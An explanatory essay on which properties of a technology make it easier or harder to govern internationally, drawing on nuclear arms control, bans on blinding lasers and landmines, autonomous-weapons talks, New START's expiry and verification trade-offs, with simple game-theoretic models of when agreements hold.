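# Which properties of a technology make it easier or harder to govern internationally

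## What does it mean to govern a technology internationally?

International governance of a technology means the rules, institutions and joint projects through which states steer how people make, spread or use it. Some technologies have a lot of it and others almost none. Nuclear energy has perhaps the most elaborate system. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, check that nobody diverts nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. In 2025 they carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states and kept nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras in place, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

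Offensive software, meaning programs for breaking into other people's computers to spy or do damage, has no comparable arrangement, and no inspectorate looks for it. States agreed in 2015 on eleven norms of responsible behaviour in cyberspace, but the European Union's *EU Statement* (2026) to a United Nations meeting still describes them as voluntary and non-binding.

Scholars dispute how much of this difference comes from the technologies themselves. Drawing mainly on nuclear weapons and the Internet, Drezner (2019) argues in *Technological change and international relations* that the nature of a technology alters its effects on world politics. The extent to which governments drive the innovation also alters those effects, and politics in turn shapes the pace of technological change. The five properties most likely to account for the technology's part of the difference are its military use,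 economies of scale, barriers to entry, number of end users and dependence on physical infrastructure. Testing these properties requires defining both them and "governance" more tightly than is usual.

### Four kinds of governance

In a restraint agreement, states limit or give up something they could otherwise build or use, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they capped their missile launchers in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s. In supply control, those who have a technology try to keep others from getting it, usually through export licences. For example, governments coordinate their export controls on conventional arms and related goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that the arrangement is not a binding treaty and relies on transparency and peer pressure. A coordination agreement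 sets common standards or divides a shared resource, and most parties gain from keeping to it. The conventions that stop radio stations from interfering with each other are an example. In a joint operation, states own and run the technology together through one organisation, as a group of mostly European states does with the particle accelerators at CERN.

People who propose new institutions tend to draw on all of these at once. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars of artificial intelligence (AI) have used CERN, the International Civil Aviation Organization and various arms control treaties as models, although joining CERN is very different from scrapping missiles. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a survey by Maas and Villalobos that sorted 47 proposals more finely, by seven functions ranging from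 building scientific consensus to distributing benefits. Sorting by function is useful for designing an institution, but to understand what makes a technology easier or harder to govern, it helps more to sort by what each state has to do and whether it would prefer not to do it.

These kinds of governance differ sharply in how much reason a state has to cheat. Sharing radio frequencies is a coordination problem, because a country that broadcasts on its neighbour's frequency also spoils its own signal and so has little reason to cheat. But a country that secretly keeps its missiles while its rival scraps its own comes out ahead, at least for a while. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, yet both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual cheating. Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) argue in *International governance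 of advancing artificial intelligence* that shared norms can be enough for a coordination problem, whereas a Prisoner's Dilemma may need explicit rewards and sanctions. Supply control does not need the consent of the states it shuts out, but the suppliers must keep cooperating with each other.

A single property can therefore help one kind of governance and hinder another. Economies of scale can do both. Emery‑Xu and colleagues suggest that states could pool their resources in one international body whose technological lead would discourage others from competing, which is an argument for joint operation. They also observe that regulating or breaking up large domestic firms could severely weaken them against foreign competitors, and a government that fears this has a reason not to accept restraints. Similarly, a large number of users makes a common standard more valuable but a ban much harder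 to police.

Institutions often mix these kinds of governance. The IAEA's statute, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), directs the agency to spread the peaceful benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help is not used for military purposes.

### Five properties that are easy to confuse

Military use covers how much a technology adds to a state's armed strength and how its military uses relate to its civilian ones. Weaponisation is the development or use of a technology as a weapon or as part of one. A technology is dual use if it has both civilian and military applications, which is roughly how the European Commission defines the term. Harris, Acton and Lin show in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* that biologists often use the term more broadly. Their concern may be a terrorist's misuse of legitimate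 research, and one proposal for overseeing biotechnology also covers accidents. Even in the narrower sense, almost all technology is dual use to some degree, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) write in *Dual Use Deception*. They add that this creates a dilemma for states, which want to curb costly military competition without losing valuable civilian uses. Because the label "dual use" applies so widely, it can't explain why states govern one technology and not another. The explanation has to include the degree to which a technology is dual use and how easily an observer can tell the two uses apart.

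Economies of scale and barriers to entry are the pair that people most often run together. An economy of scale is a fall in the cost per unit as output or use grows. A barrier to entry is what a newcomer needs (money, material, skill, time) before producing anything useful at all. Suppose that setting up costs F and each further unit costs c. The average cost of q units is then

F/q + c

and economies of scale describe how fast this falls as q rises, whereas F is the money part of the barrier. In 2024 Emery‑Xu and colleagues put the computing power behind many frontier AI applications at around $100 million, and the cost of operating a model at as little as a few cents per use. With F at $100 million and c at two cents, a million uses cost about $100 each and ten billion uses cost three cents each. The newcomer still has to find the $100 million before the first one.

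A high fixed cost, F, produces both economies of scale and a barrier to entry, so the two look alike, but a technology can have one without the other. A student can write a useful program on an old laptop, and since copies cost almost nothing, the average cost per copy falls sharply as the program spreads. The program has strong economies of scale but hardly any barrier to entry. Conversely, a process that depends on rare skill may be very hard to start and no cheaper per unit at volume. *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2023) makes the related point that the harder expertise and facilities are to acquire, the longer a country needs to develop a technology by itself, whether or not it can get the materials.

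The number of end users is the number of people and organisations that use a technology. It is separate from the number of producers and the number of states that would have to sign an agreement. Emery‑Xu and colleagues note that one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines currently required to produce the most advanced computer chips, while billions of people will deal with the AI systems that advanced chips make possible. Enforcing a rule about making the machines would therefore mean monitoring one firm, whereas enforcing a rule about using AI would mean monitoring a large part of humanity.

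A technology depends on physical infrastructure to the extent that it needs particular materials, machines or buildings that an outsider could find, count or withhold. Any of these is a chokepoint if the technology cannot do without it and few actors hold it. Infrastructure often raises the barrier to entry, but either can exist without the other. A trade secret can keep entrants out without any infrastructure, and a customer who rents a data centre by the hour depends on heavy infrastructure without having to build it. Cyber weapons need little physical infrastructure. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Concluding Observations*, their key ingredient is information technology, which is available wherever there are computers.

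### Wanting an agreement and being able to keep one

An agreement can fail because states don't want it, or because they want it but can't make it hold. The study of strategic trade controls draws this distinction for export policy, rating each technology separately for how desirable and how feasible controls would be. For offensive software, the debate is still mostly about whether states want an agreement. Digital Watch's *UN Cyber norms* reports that some states consider the existing voluntary framework sufficient if fully implemented, while others are open to new binding obligations.

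In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) argues that nearly every issue involves both a coordination problem and a Prisoner's Dilemma, one after the other. Earlier scholars had asked which of the two a given issue was. States first bargain over which of many possible deals to adopt, and then they face the temptation to break it. Fearon thinks air traffic guidelines are among the few agreements that may largely enforce themselves. If states expect to live with a deal for a long time, the threat of future retaliation carries more weight and the deal is easier to enforce. But the terms also matter more, so each side has more reason to hold out for better ones.

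Rabitz (2025), in *A theory of international technology regulation*, argues that robust agreements on a new technology are hard to reach because its effects are uncertain and a few states hold most of the capacity. Both obstacles ease with time, but lock-in also sets in, meaning that the technology and its rules become harder to change once society has built itself around them. By the time states could agree on strong rules, they are less free to depart from the weak ones they started with.

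Parties' willingness to make an agreement depends partly on whether they can feasibly verify it, meaning check that everyone is keeping it. Verification may involve inspections, sensors, records or intelligence. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between two rival countries and finds that cooperation can hold only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating, so a pause may not be worth agreeing to even when effective monitoring is possible.

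### When does an agreement hold?

One inequality can express the basic logic of enforcement. In a simple model, two identical states choose each year whether to keep a restraint agreement or cheat. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) sets out the usual notation for the yearly payoffs: T for cheating while the other side complies, R for mutual restraint and P for mutual defection, with T > R > P. Each state gives next year a weight of δ relative to this one, where δ is between 0 and 1. This weight can also stand for the chance that the relationship continues. The other side detects a year of cheating with probability ψ. Once it does, the agreement collapses for good and both states get P every year from then on.

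Keeping the agreement is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Cheating once brings T this year. After that the state gets R for ever if nobody noticed and P for ever if somebody did. Honesty is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δ[(1 − ψ)R + ψP]/(1 − δ)

Subtracting R/(1 − δ) from both sides and rearranging gives T − R ≤ ψδ(R − P)/(1 − δ). The left side is the one-off gain from cheating, and the right side is the expected loss afterwards. Dividing by R − P puts the payoffs on one side:

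(T − R)/(R − P) ≤ ψδ/(1 − δ)

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a version of this for any number of players. Only a single year of cheating needs testing, because if that brings no gain, neither does any longer plan. The paper also shows that when the inequality fails, no cleverer scheme of public threats can sustain permanent full cooperation, provided nobody can push a cheater below P.

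If δ is 0.9, the right side is 4.5 when the chance of detection is 0.5, and 0.9 when it is 0.1. If T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, cheating gains 2 once and a collapse loses 2 every year afterwards, so the left side is 1. The agreement therefore holds at the higher detection rate and narrowly fails at the lower one. The break-even chance is one in nine. Even if detection is certain, the right side only reaches 9, so better inspection can't sustain an agreement on a technology for which one year's cheating gains more than nine times the yearly value of restraint.

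The five properties affect different terms. Military value raises T, since a secret weapon is worth more when the other side has none. It can also lower P, because an open arms race is expensive and dangerous, and that makes restraint more worth protecting. Military value could therefore make restraint easier or harder to sustain. Physical infrastructure mostly raises ψ by giving inspectors something to look at. A large number of end users lowers ψ, and probably also lowers R if the limits deprive many people of civilian benefits. Economies of scale can raise ψ by concentrating production in a few big sites, but they also raise T where being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead.

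Barriers to entry deter cheating partly by delaying the gain. If a cheater must build for five years before gaining anything, the present value of T is smaller, and the other side has five yearly chances to notice. If each year's chance is 0.1 and independent of the others, the chance of detection over the five years is about 41 per cent. δ depends mainly on politics, except when a technology is so decisive that its first owner could end the contest, because there may then be no later years to value.

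The inequality does not include the payoff to a state that complies while its rival cheats, conventionally called S, because a would-be cheater never receives it. The complying state does, so a government that fears being cheated may refuse to sign an agreement that is perfectly stable according to the formula. This is another reason to distinguish willingness from feasibility.

The model is crude in other ways. It assumes identical states, but real states differ, and the condition has to hold for each of them, so the agreement survives only if it holds for the state most tempted to defect. The only punishment in the model is the agreement's collapse. *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements* (2022) makes the same assumption about a deal on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, but governments can also impose sanctions, suspend part of a treaty or complain. Dasdan's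 version also leaves out outside sanctions and false alarms, and it treats detection as a plain yes or no. In practice, inspections can be inconclusive. A statement published by the UK government (2026) reports that Iran had kept IAEA inspectors out of everything except the Bushehr power plant since the agency's previous board meeting, and that the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about previously declared material that included 440 kg of highly enriched uranium.

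In this model, the terms also stay fixed from year to year, but they will change when the technology is moving fast. In Gan's example, as the rivals' computing power grows during the pause, a secret advance takes less time to succeed and more monitoring to deter. Cooperation can be sustained for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unviable from the first day.

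## Does military value make states more or less willing to accept limits?

Governments most want to own weapons that could decide a war, and most fear a rival having them. In the repeated game described above, military value therefore makes cheating more tempting, but it also gives both sides an interest in avoiding an open arms race.

That interest is strongest when the danger is obvious. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Within a year they had set up a direct communications link and, with Britain, signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Fear probably also affects how much verification states will accept. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggested that states would not accept as heavy a verification burden for AI as for nuclear weapons, because they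 gave AI security a fairly low priority, but that the gap might narrow as the risks became more pressing.

A technology's destructive power also tends to put governments in charge of it instead of firms. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the federal government the owner of the country's fissile material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, so American negotiators could later make promises about it without first getting a private industry to cooperate.

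A little algebra shows how these effects combine. Suppose that one state is ahead. Unrestrained competition gives it an advantage worth a, at the other state's expense, and costs each of them c in money, danger and damage. The leader ends up with a − c and the follower with −a − c. Now suppose that an agreement removes the cost c but leaves the leader with an advantage b. The leader prefers the agreement if b > a − c, and the follower prefers it if b < a + c. Both therefore gain from any deal in which

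a − c < b < a + c

A complete ban sets b at zero, so the leader accepts it only if c is larger than a. If a is 4 and c is 3, the leader will refuse a ban, but a treaty that preserved an advantage of 2 would suit both sides. If c is 10 instead, a ban suits both sides. Military value raises a for the leader and, if the weapon is destructive enough, raises c for everyone. These sums depend on both sides complying and agreeing about the numbers, and in practice they often fail to do either.

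### Which weapons tolerate regulation?

Drawing on history, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, divide the conditions for controlling a weapon into desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on the weapon's military value weighed against its perceived horribleness. Feasibility depends on factors such as whether states can draw a clear line between what they allow and what they forbid, whether they can verify compliance, and how many of them have to take part.

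In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, the legal scholar Watts (2015) identifies six features of weapons: effectiveness, novelty, deployment, medical compatibility (whether doctors can treat the wounds with existing methods), disruptiveness and notoriety.

According to *The Killer Robots Are Here* (Crootof, 2015), a ban on a weapon is more likely to succeed if the weapon is ineffective and if armed forces have another way of doing the same job, have not yet integrated the weapon, and understand its effects well. It also helps if the weapon causes needless suffering or cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, if the public is outraged, if the ban is clear and narrow, and if other states can spot violations.

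All three lists say that military usefulness makes a ban harder to achieve and that revulsion makes it easier. They disagree more about the other factors. Scharre and Lamberth consider verification central to feasibility, but it is not among Watts's six features, which mostly concern the weapon itself and how people react to it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), which draws on Crootof, Watts and Scharre, adds that agreements are harder to sustain when more actors can get the technology and when one state's defection gives others a reason to defect. No outside authority can force a state to comply, so states mostly rely on reciprocity.

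Novelty is hard to use for prediction because these lists count it both for and against a ban. Crootof says that being new and poorly understood counts against banning a weapon, but that not yet being integrated into armies counts in favour, and a new weapon usually has both features. Disruption is also ambiguous. Crootof expects a weapon that upsets the military order to be harder to regulate, while Scharre and Lamberth think states have more reason to limit a destabilising weapon.

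Nuclear weapons look like a clear exception, because if states resisted regulating effective weapons, these should be the least regulated of all. Part of the explanation is that the lists mostly concern bans, and no nuclear-armed state has ever accepted a ban on nuclear weapons or joined the 2017 treaty that imposes one. The nuclear powers have agreed to limits on numbers, on testing and on the spread of nuclear weapons to other states, all of which let them stay armed. In the algebra above, states can often find a value of b that both sides prefer to an arms race, but for a weapon this valuable it is unlikely to be zero.

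### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and every way of making one required uranium. That March a group of American officials and scientists set out how the world might use this dependence on uranium to control the bomb, in what became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. They doubted that inspectors could police rival national programmes, because much of the same work served both power stations and bombs. They proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and the dangerous plants instead. The authority would spread the plants among several countries, so that if a state seized those on its own soil, the others would have both a warning and the means to respond.

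Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a version of this plan to the United Nations (UN) Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He added that no country should be able to use its UN Security Council veto to protect a violator from punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban the weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, then settle the details of control, and the veto would stay. The commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet consent, the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

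The chokepoint was real, but the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed mostly about the transition to international control. Under the American sequence, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own work while the United States still had bombs. Even afterwards, only the Americans would have known from experience how to build them. Under the Soviet sequence, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before it could check what Stalin's scientists were doing. Some final settlement might have left both better off than an arms race, but either sequence would have left one of them exposed before they reached it. Historians still disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted any plan.

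By 1972, when the first SALT agreements capped American and Soviet missile launchers, the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States. Uranium was the same as it had been in 1946, but the American lead had shrunk, so the United States had less to give up and the Soviet Union had less to resent.

### Blinding lasers and landmines

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers fits the lists almost perfectly. It bans lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently and forbids states to transfer them. Armies had deployed hardly any, although China was marketing a portable model and the United States, which had been developing tactical laser weapons for years, resisted restrictions until late 1995. The weapon was horrifying, doctors could not undo the injury, and soldiers had plenty of other ways to disable an enemy. The ban was also narrow, so armies kept their laser rangefinders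 and target markers, which may blind someone by accident.

Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* presents the protocol on blinding lasers as a model for banning autonomous weapons before they spread. *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof, 2015) agrees that new regulation is needed but argues that this comparison overlooks crucial differences. Armies that gave up blinding lasers lost one kind of weapon, whereas engineers can add autonomy to drones, tanks and submarines, and many armed forces want it.

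Banning a weapon early does not always work. In 1899 states meeting at The Hague agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. Aircraft improved, several great powers did not join the 1907 renewal, and both sides bombed cities from the air in the First World War.

Anti-personnel landmines were old, cheap and in wide use when states set out to ban them. A review conference in 1996 tightened the existing rules but could not reach consensus on a ban, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate outside the UN machinery. The resulting treaty opened for signature in Ottawa in December 1997. More than 160 states eventually joined, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not. The main reason the United States gave was the defence of South Korea.

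The mine ban treaty is good evidence that states will give up a weapon they already have, but weaker evidence that they will give up one they expect to need. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* uses the 1996 rules on mines to argue that regulation is more likely than a ban to win compliance from countries such as the United States, China and Russia. All five large states that refused the ban accepted those rules, which allow mines under certain conditions. Getting them to join required much weaker rules, under which Russia could still lay mines on a vast scale in Ukraine.

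Russia's war then changed the minds of some states that had accepted the ban. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving. They said the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed more freedom to choose how to defend the alliance's eastern flank. Finland, which has a 1,340-kilometre border with Russia and had joined the treaty only in 2012, announced on 1 April that it would prepare to leave too.

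In 2025, the parliaments of Latvia (16 April), Lithuania (8 May), Estonia (4 June) and Finland (19 June) voted to leave the Mine Ban Treaty, as did the lower house of Poland's parliament (25 June). The withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025 for the three Baltic states, 10 January 2026 for Finland and 20 February 2026 for Poland. Ukraine, which complained that Russia had never accepted the same restriction, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and a state that is at war when its six months' notice runs out cannot complete a withdrawal until the war ends.

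These governments had revised their estimates of how likely they were to need mines and what it would mean to fight without them against an enemy that had them, although the mines had not changed much since 1997. Norway also borders Russia but decided to stay in the treaty, so the threat alone does not explain why the others left.

### Who wants a treaty on autonomous weapons?

UN guidance defines autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. States have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 framework that also produced the laser protocol. The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. It adopted its most recent protocol in 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

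Proposals for the next step on autonomous weapons grew weaker during the autumn of 2026. In October, seven countries called for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Later that month Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. The review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without adopting either proposal. It gave an expert group two years to draft an instrument and put off deciding whether the text would be legally binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

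Estimates of support for a treaty on autonomous weapons depend on what one counts. On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution calling for negotiations. Nine abstained, and the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. But the resolution asked for "an instrument", which need not be a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a lower figure, though Jurist describes those 98 as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. Stop Killer Robots also counts 130 supporters worldwide, more than the number of CCW members.

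Governments are not all simply for or against a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, found that they weigh more factors in private than the public argument suggests. Britain, France and Germany, for instance, proposed negotiating first and leaving the legal form open, a campaigner told Reuters (*US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, The Straits Times, 2026).

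Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol in Geneva. Supporters of a treaty argue that lawmakers wrote the existing laws of war without automated targeting in mind, that autonomous weapons can behave unpredictably, and that nobody may be accountable when they kill the wrong people. Many also think it is wrong in itself for a machine to decide who dies. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve meaningful human control over the use of force, and it regretted that the conference did not start negotiating them (ICRC 2026). The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

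The United States argued against a treaty on autonomous weapons in a working paper of 4 November, summarised in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). It said that the laws of war already apply, that states could adopt and update non-binding rules faster as the technology changes, and that a treaty would create separate legal regimes for states that ratify it and those that don't. It also said that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians. It proposed five more years of work on a non-binding text. Russia also considers existing law sufficient, and has argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. India and Turkey also prefer guidelines to a treaty, diplomats told Reuters (*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous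 weapons talks outcome*, Le Poidevin, 2026).

The American point about speed has some force, since a CCW protocol can take years to negotiate and more years to ratify. The United States is partly responsible for the problem of separate regimes, which would matter much less if it ratified. Whether autonomy makes attacks more precise is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies by system, which is a better reason for narrow rules than for no rules.

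Military value explains some of this split. The United States, Russia and Israel are major military powers with a lot to gain from autonomous weapons, and most of the states that led the campaign for a treaty have less to give up. But military value can hardly explain all of it, because Britain, France and Germany also have large arms industries and took a softer position.

Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, judged that a widely ratified treaty specific to these weapons was unlikely in the near future, mainly because states were unsure how effective the weapons would be. States still have no such treaty, but that uncertainty no longer explains this as well, because armies have since used AI-assisted, semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. States at first wanted to keep their options open, but as the weapons' value has become clearer, the strongest military powers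 have more to lose from a ban.

### What happened after New START expired?

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, suggests that limits can lapse even when the technology is easy to verify. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to Advance.hr's *Kremlj traži hitne nuklearne pregovore* (2026). These are about as easy to check as weapons get. Missile silos and bomber bases are visible to satellites, and the treaty allowed up to eighteen on-site inspections a year. Even so, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. It permitted only one extension, which the two sides had used in 2021.

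Moscow and Washington could still have kept to the limits voluntarily. Moscow offered to do so for another year, but Washington said it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked, but there was little agreement on what should come next. By late September, the Kremlin's spokesman was complaining that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026).

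Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said New START was not extended because the United States wanted to be free to expand its deployed forces (Sputnik, *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear Capability*, 2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and the ambassador did not mention Russia's suspension of the treaty.

The American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports. China has little reason to accept limits. It has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, according to Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear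 risks* (2026).

A deal that includes China is harder to reach than the old two-way one because China's arsenal is much smaller than the other two. The United States and Russia had roughly equal arsenals, so equal ceilings suited both. If China got the same ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads, it could more than double its total current stockpile, which the United States would not want. Ceilings that kept today's proportions would hold China to a smaller arsenal by treaty. Silos and bombers are as easy to count in 2026 as they were when New START entered into force in 2011, so difficulty in counting them can't explain why the limits lapsed.

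### Do states ban only what they don't need?

Sceptics of arms control argue that states accept bans only on weapons of no great value to them, so the treaties add little. In their view, states gave up blinding lasers because they had little use for them, refuse to give up autonomous weapons because those are useful, and in several cases went back to landmines as soon as they felt threatened.

The objection that states ban only useless weapons can easily become circular, if the only evidence that a weapon was useless is that states agreed to ban it. A fair test needs evidence from before the ban of how useful the weapon was. For landmines, some of this evidence supports the objection. In 1996 the Red Cross published a study of 26 conflicts which concluded that mines had only limited military value, and campaigners used it to argue for the ban. The armies that still relied on mines evidently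 disagreed, and several of the largest belong to states that never joined the ban.

Chemical weapons are the best example of states accepting limits on weapons with military value. Armies used them in the First World War, causing roughly a million casualties, including about 90,000 deaths. States banned their use in war in 1925, though many reserved the right to retaliate in kind. In the Second World War, the main European powers held large stocks of gas but did not use them against each other on the battlefield. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 required states to destroy their stocks, and the United States and Russia did so, though each had tens of thousands of tonnes.

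Gas had arguably lost much of its military value by then, because troops with masks and protective suits can fight through it and the nuclear powers had a more frightening deterrent. But it was still useful. Iraq used it to considerable effect against Iranian troops in the 1980s, and the Syrian government later used it against its own people. The ban on chemical weapons is therefore a counterexample to the claim that states never ban a weapon that works, though it is consistent with the narrower claim that the strongest military powers agree to a ban only when they have something else that serves the same purpose. None of the bans described here is a clear exception to that narrower claim, and neither are the limits on nuclear weapons, which left the great powers with enough warheads to destroy each other.

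## When can limits on a technology with civilian uses be checked?

New START lapsed even though American and Russian missile silos were easy to count. But states that want a limit still need a way to find out whether the other side is keeping it. Rivals seldom limit their weapons, and fear of secret cheating seems an obvious reason. Governments could remove that fear by letting foreign inspectors go wherever they like, but they hardly ever do. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is because the inspectors would also learn things unrelated to the agreement, such as how low a country's ammunition stocks are or how best to attack its bases. An agreement therefore needs enough openness to reveal cheating, but not so much that it exposes weaknesses the other side could exploit.

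### The trade-off between transparency and security

The repeated game described earlier treated the chance of detection, ψ, as fixed. Suppose instead that ψ = 0.1 + 0.7x, where x is how far a state opens itself to inspection, from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). If δ stays at 0.9, R at 3 and P at 1, but T rises from 5 to 9 because this weapon is more valuable, the agreement holds only if ψ is at least 1/3, which requires x to be at least 1/3.

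Openness also helps the state that sends the inspectors. It could tear up the agreement at any time, collecting 9 in the first year and 1 in every later year. That is worth 18 in total, against 30 for keeping the agreement. Now suppose that what its inspectors have learned adds gx to the 18, where g stands for how damaging the exposed secrets are. The inspecting state will keep the agreement only while

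18 + gx ≤ 30

If g is 24, the level of openness, x, can be as high as a half, and an agreement is possible with any x between a third and a half. If g is 48, x can't go above a quarter, which is too little to deter cheating, so no agreement is possible. Even an honest state would then refuse inspectors. But if spies and satellites already have a 0.4 chance of detecting cheating without inspectors, x can be zero, and g no longer affects whether an agreement is possible.

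Coe and Vaynman prove something similar in a more elaborate model, in which one state may arm and the other may respond by arming or attacking. They also find that if inspections expose no useful secrets, the two sides can always reach a deal, however tempting it is to cheat. Under the earlier inequality, some temptations were too great even when detection was certain. The results differ mostly because of timing. In the earlier model a cheater gains for a full year before anyone reacts, whereas Coe and Vaynman assume that a cheater can't achieve much before the other side notices. They also treat the budget for inspections as negligible, although in Gan's model of an AI pause the cost of monitoring made cooperation fail.

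Inspectors need more access when a weapon is small, quick to make, similar to something civilian, or can be made in many places. That access does more harm to the inspected country when the weapon is close to other secrets. Iraq in the 1990s was an extreme case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing the inspectors who could have confirmed this. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security office that concealed the weapons programmes also guarded him. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

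Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war without the trade-off. That is hard to establish, since the American government had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone. Their explanation of why he obstructed the inspectors is better supported, because it draws on captured recordings in which he and his officials discussed the danger that inspections posed to the regime.

### Three inspections or seven?

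In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to allow three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven (Daley, *Proving the Negative*, 2026). Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site, which would also give them an opportunity to spy.

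If seismometers had recorded 70 ambiguous tremors a year and inspectors had chosen among them at random, a single secret test would have faced a 4 per cent chance of a visit under the Soviet offer and 10 per cent under the American one, which allowed four more visits. For a series of five tests, the chance that inspectors visited at least one would have been about 20 per cent under the Soviet offer and 42 per cent under the American one. Real inspectors would have done better by picking the most suspicious tremors, but a cheater could have muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity.

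Seismology could help estimate such odds, but according to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty was tolerable. American opponents of a ban assumed a test would be easy to muffle and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as disqualifying, while supporters stressed how hard muffling would be in practice. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the one kind that needed intrusive inspection. The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so they might have failed to agree on a full ban even if they had settled on five.

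Better instruments have not ended this kind of argument. Scientists from several countries later spent two decades developing and testing ways to monitor a complete test ban. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 drew on their work but has still not entered into force. Daley, whose main subject is how states might monitor AI training, adds that better analysis lets an inspecting state infer more from the same data. The inspected state may offer less data in response.

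### What makes some dual-use technologies harder to check?

Vaynman and Volpe use this trade-off to explain why states can limit some dual-use technologies and not others. They separate two properties that the term "dual use" conflates. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. In the algebra above, low distinguishability means an agreement needs more openness, and high integration raises g, the damage that openness does.

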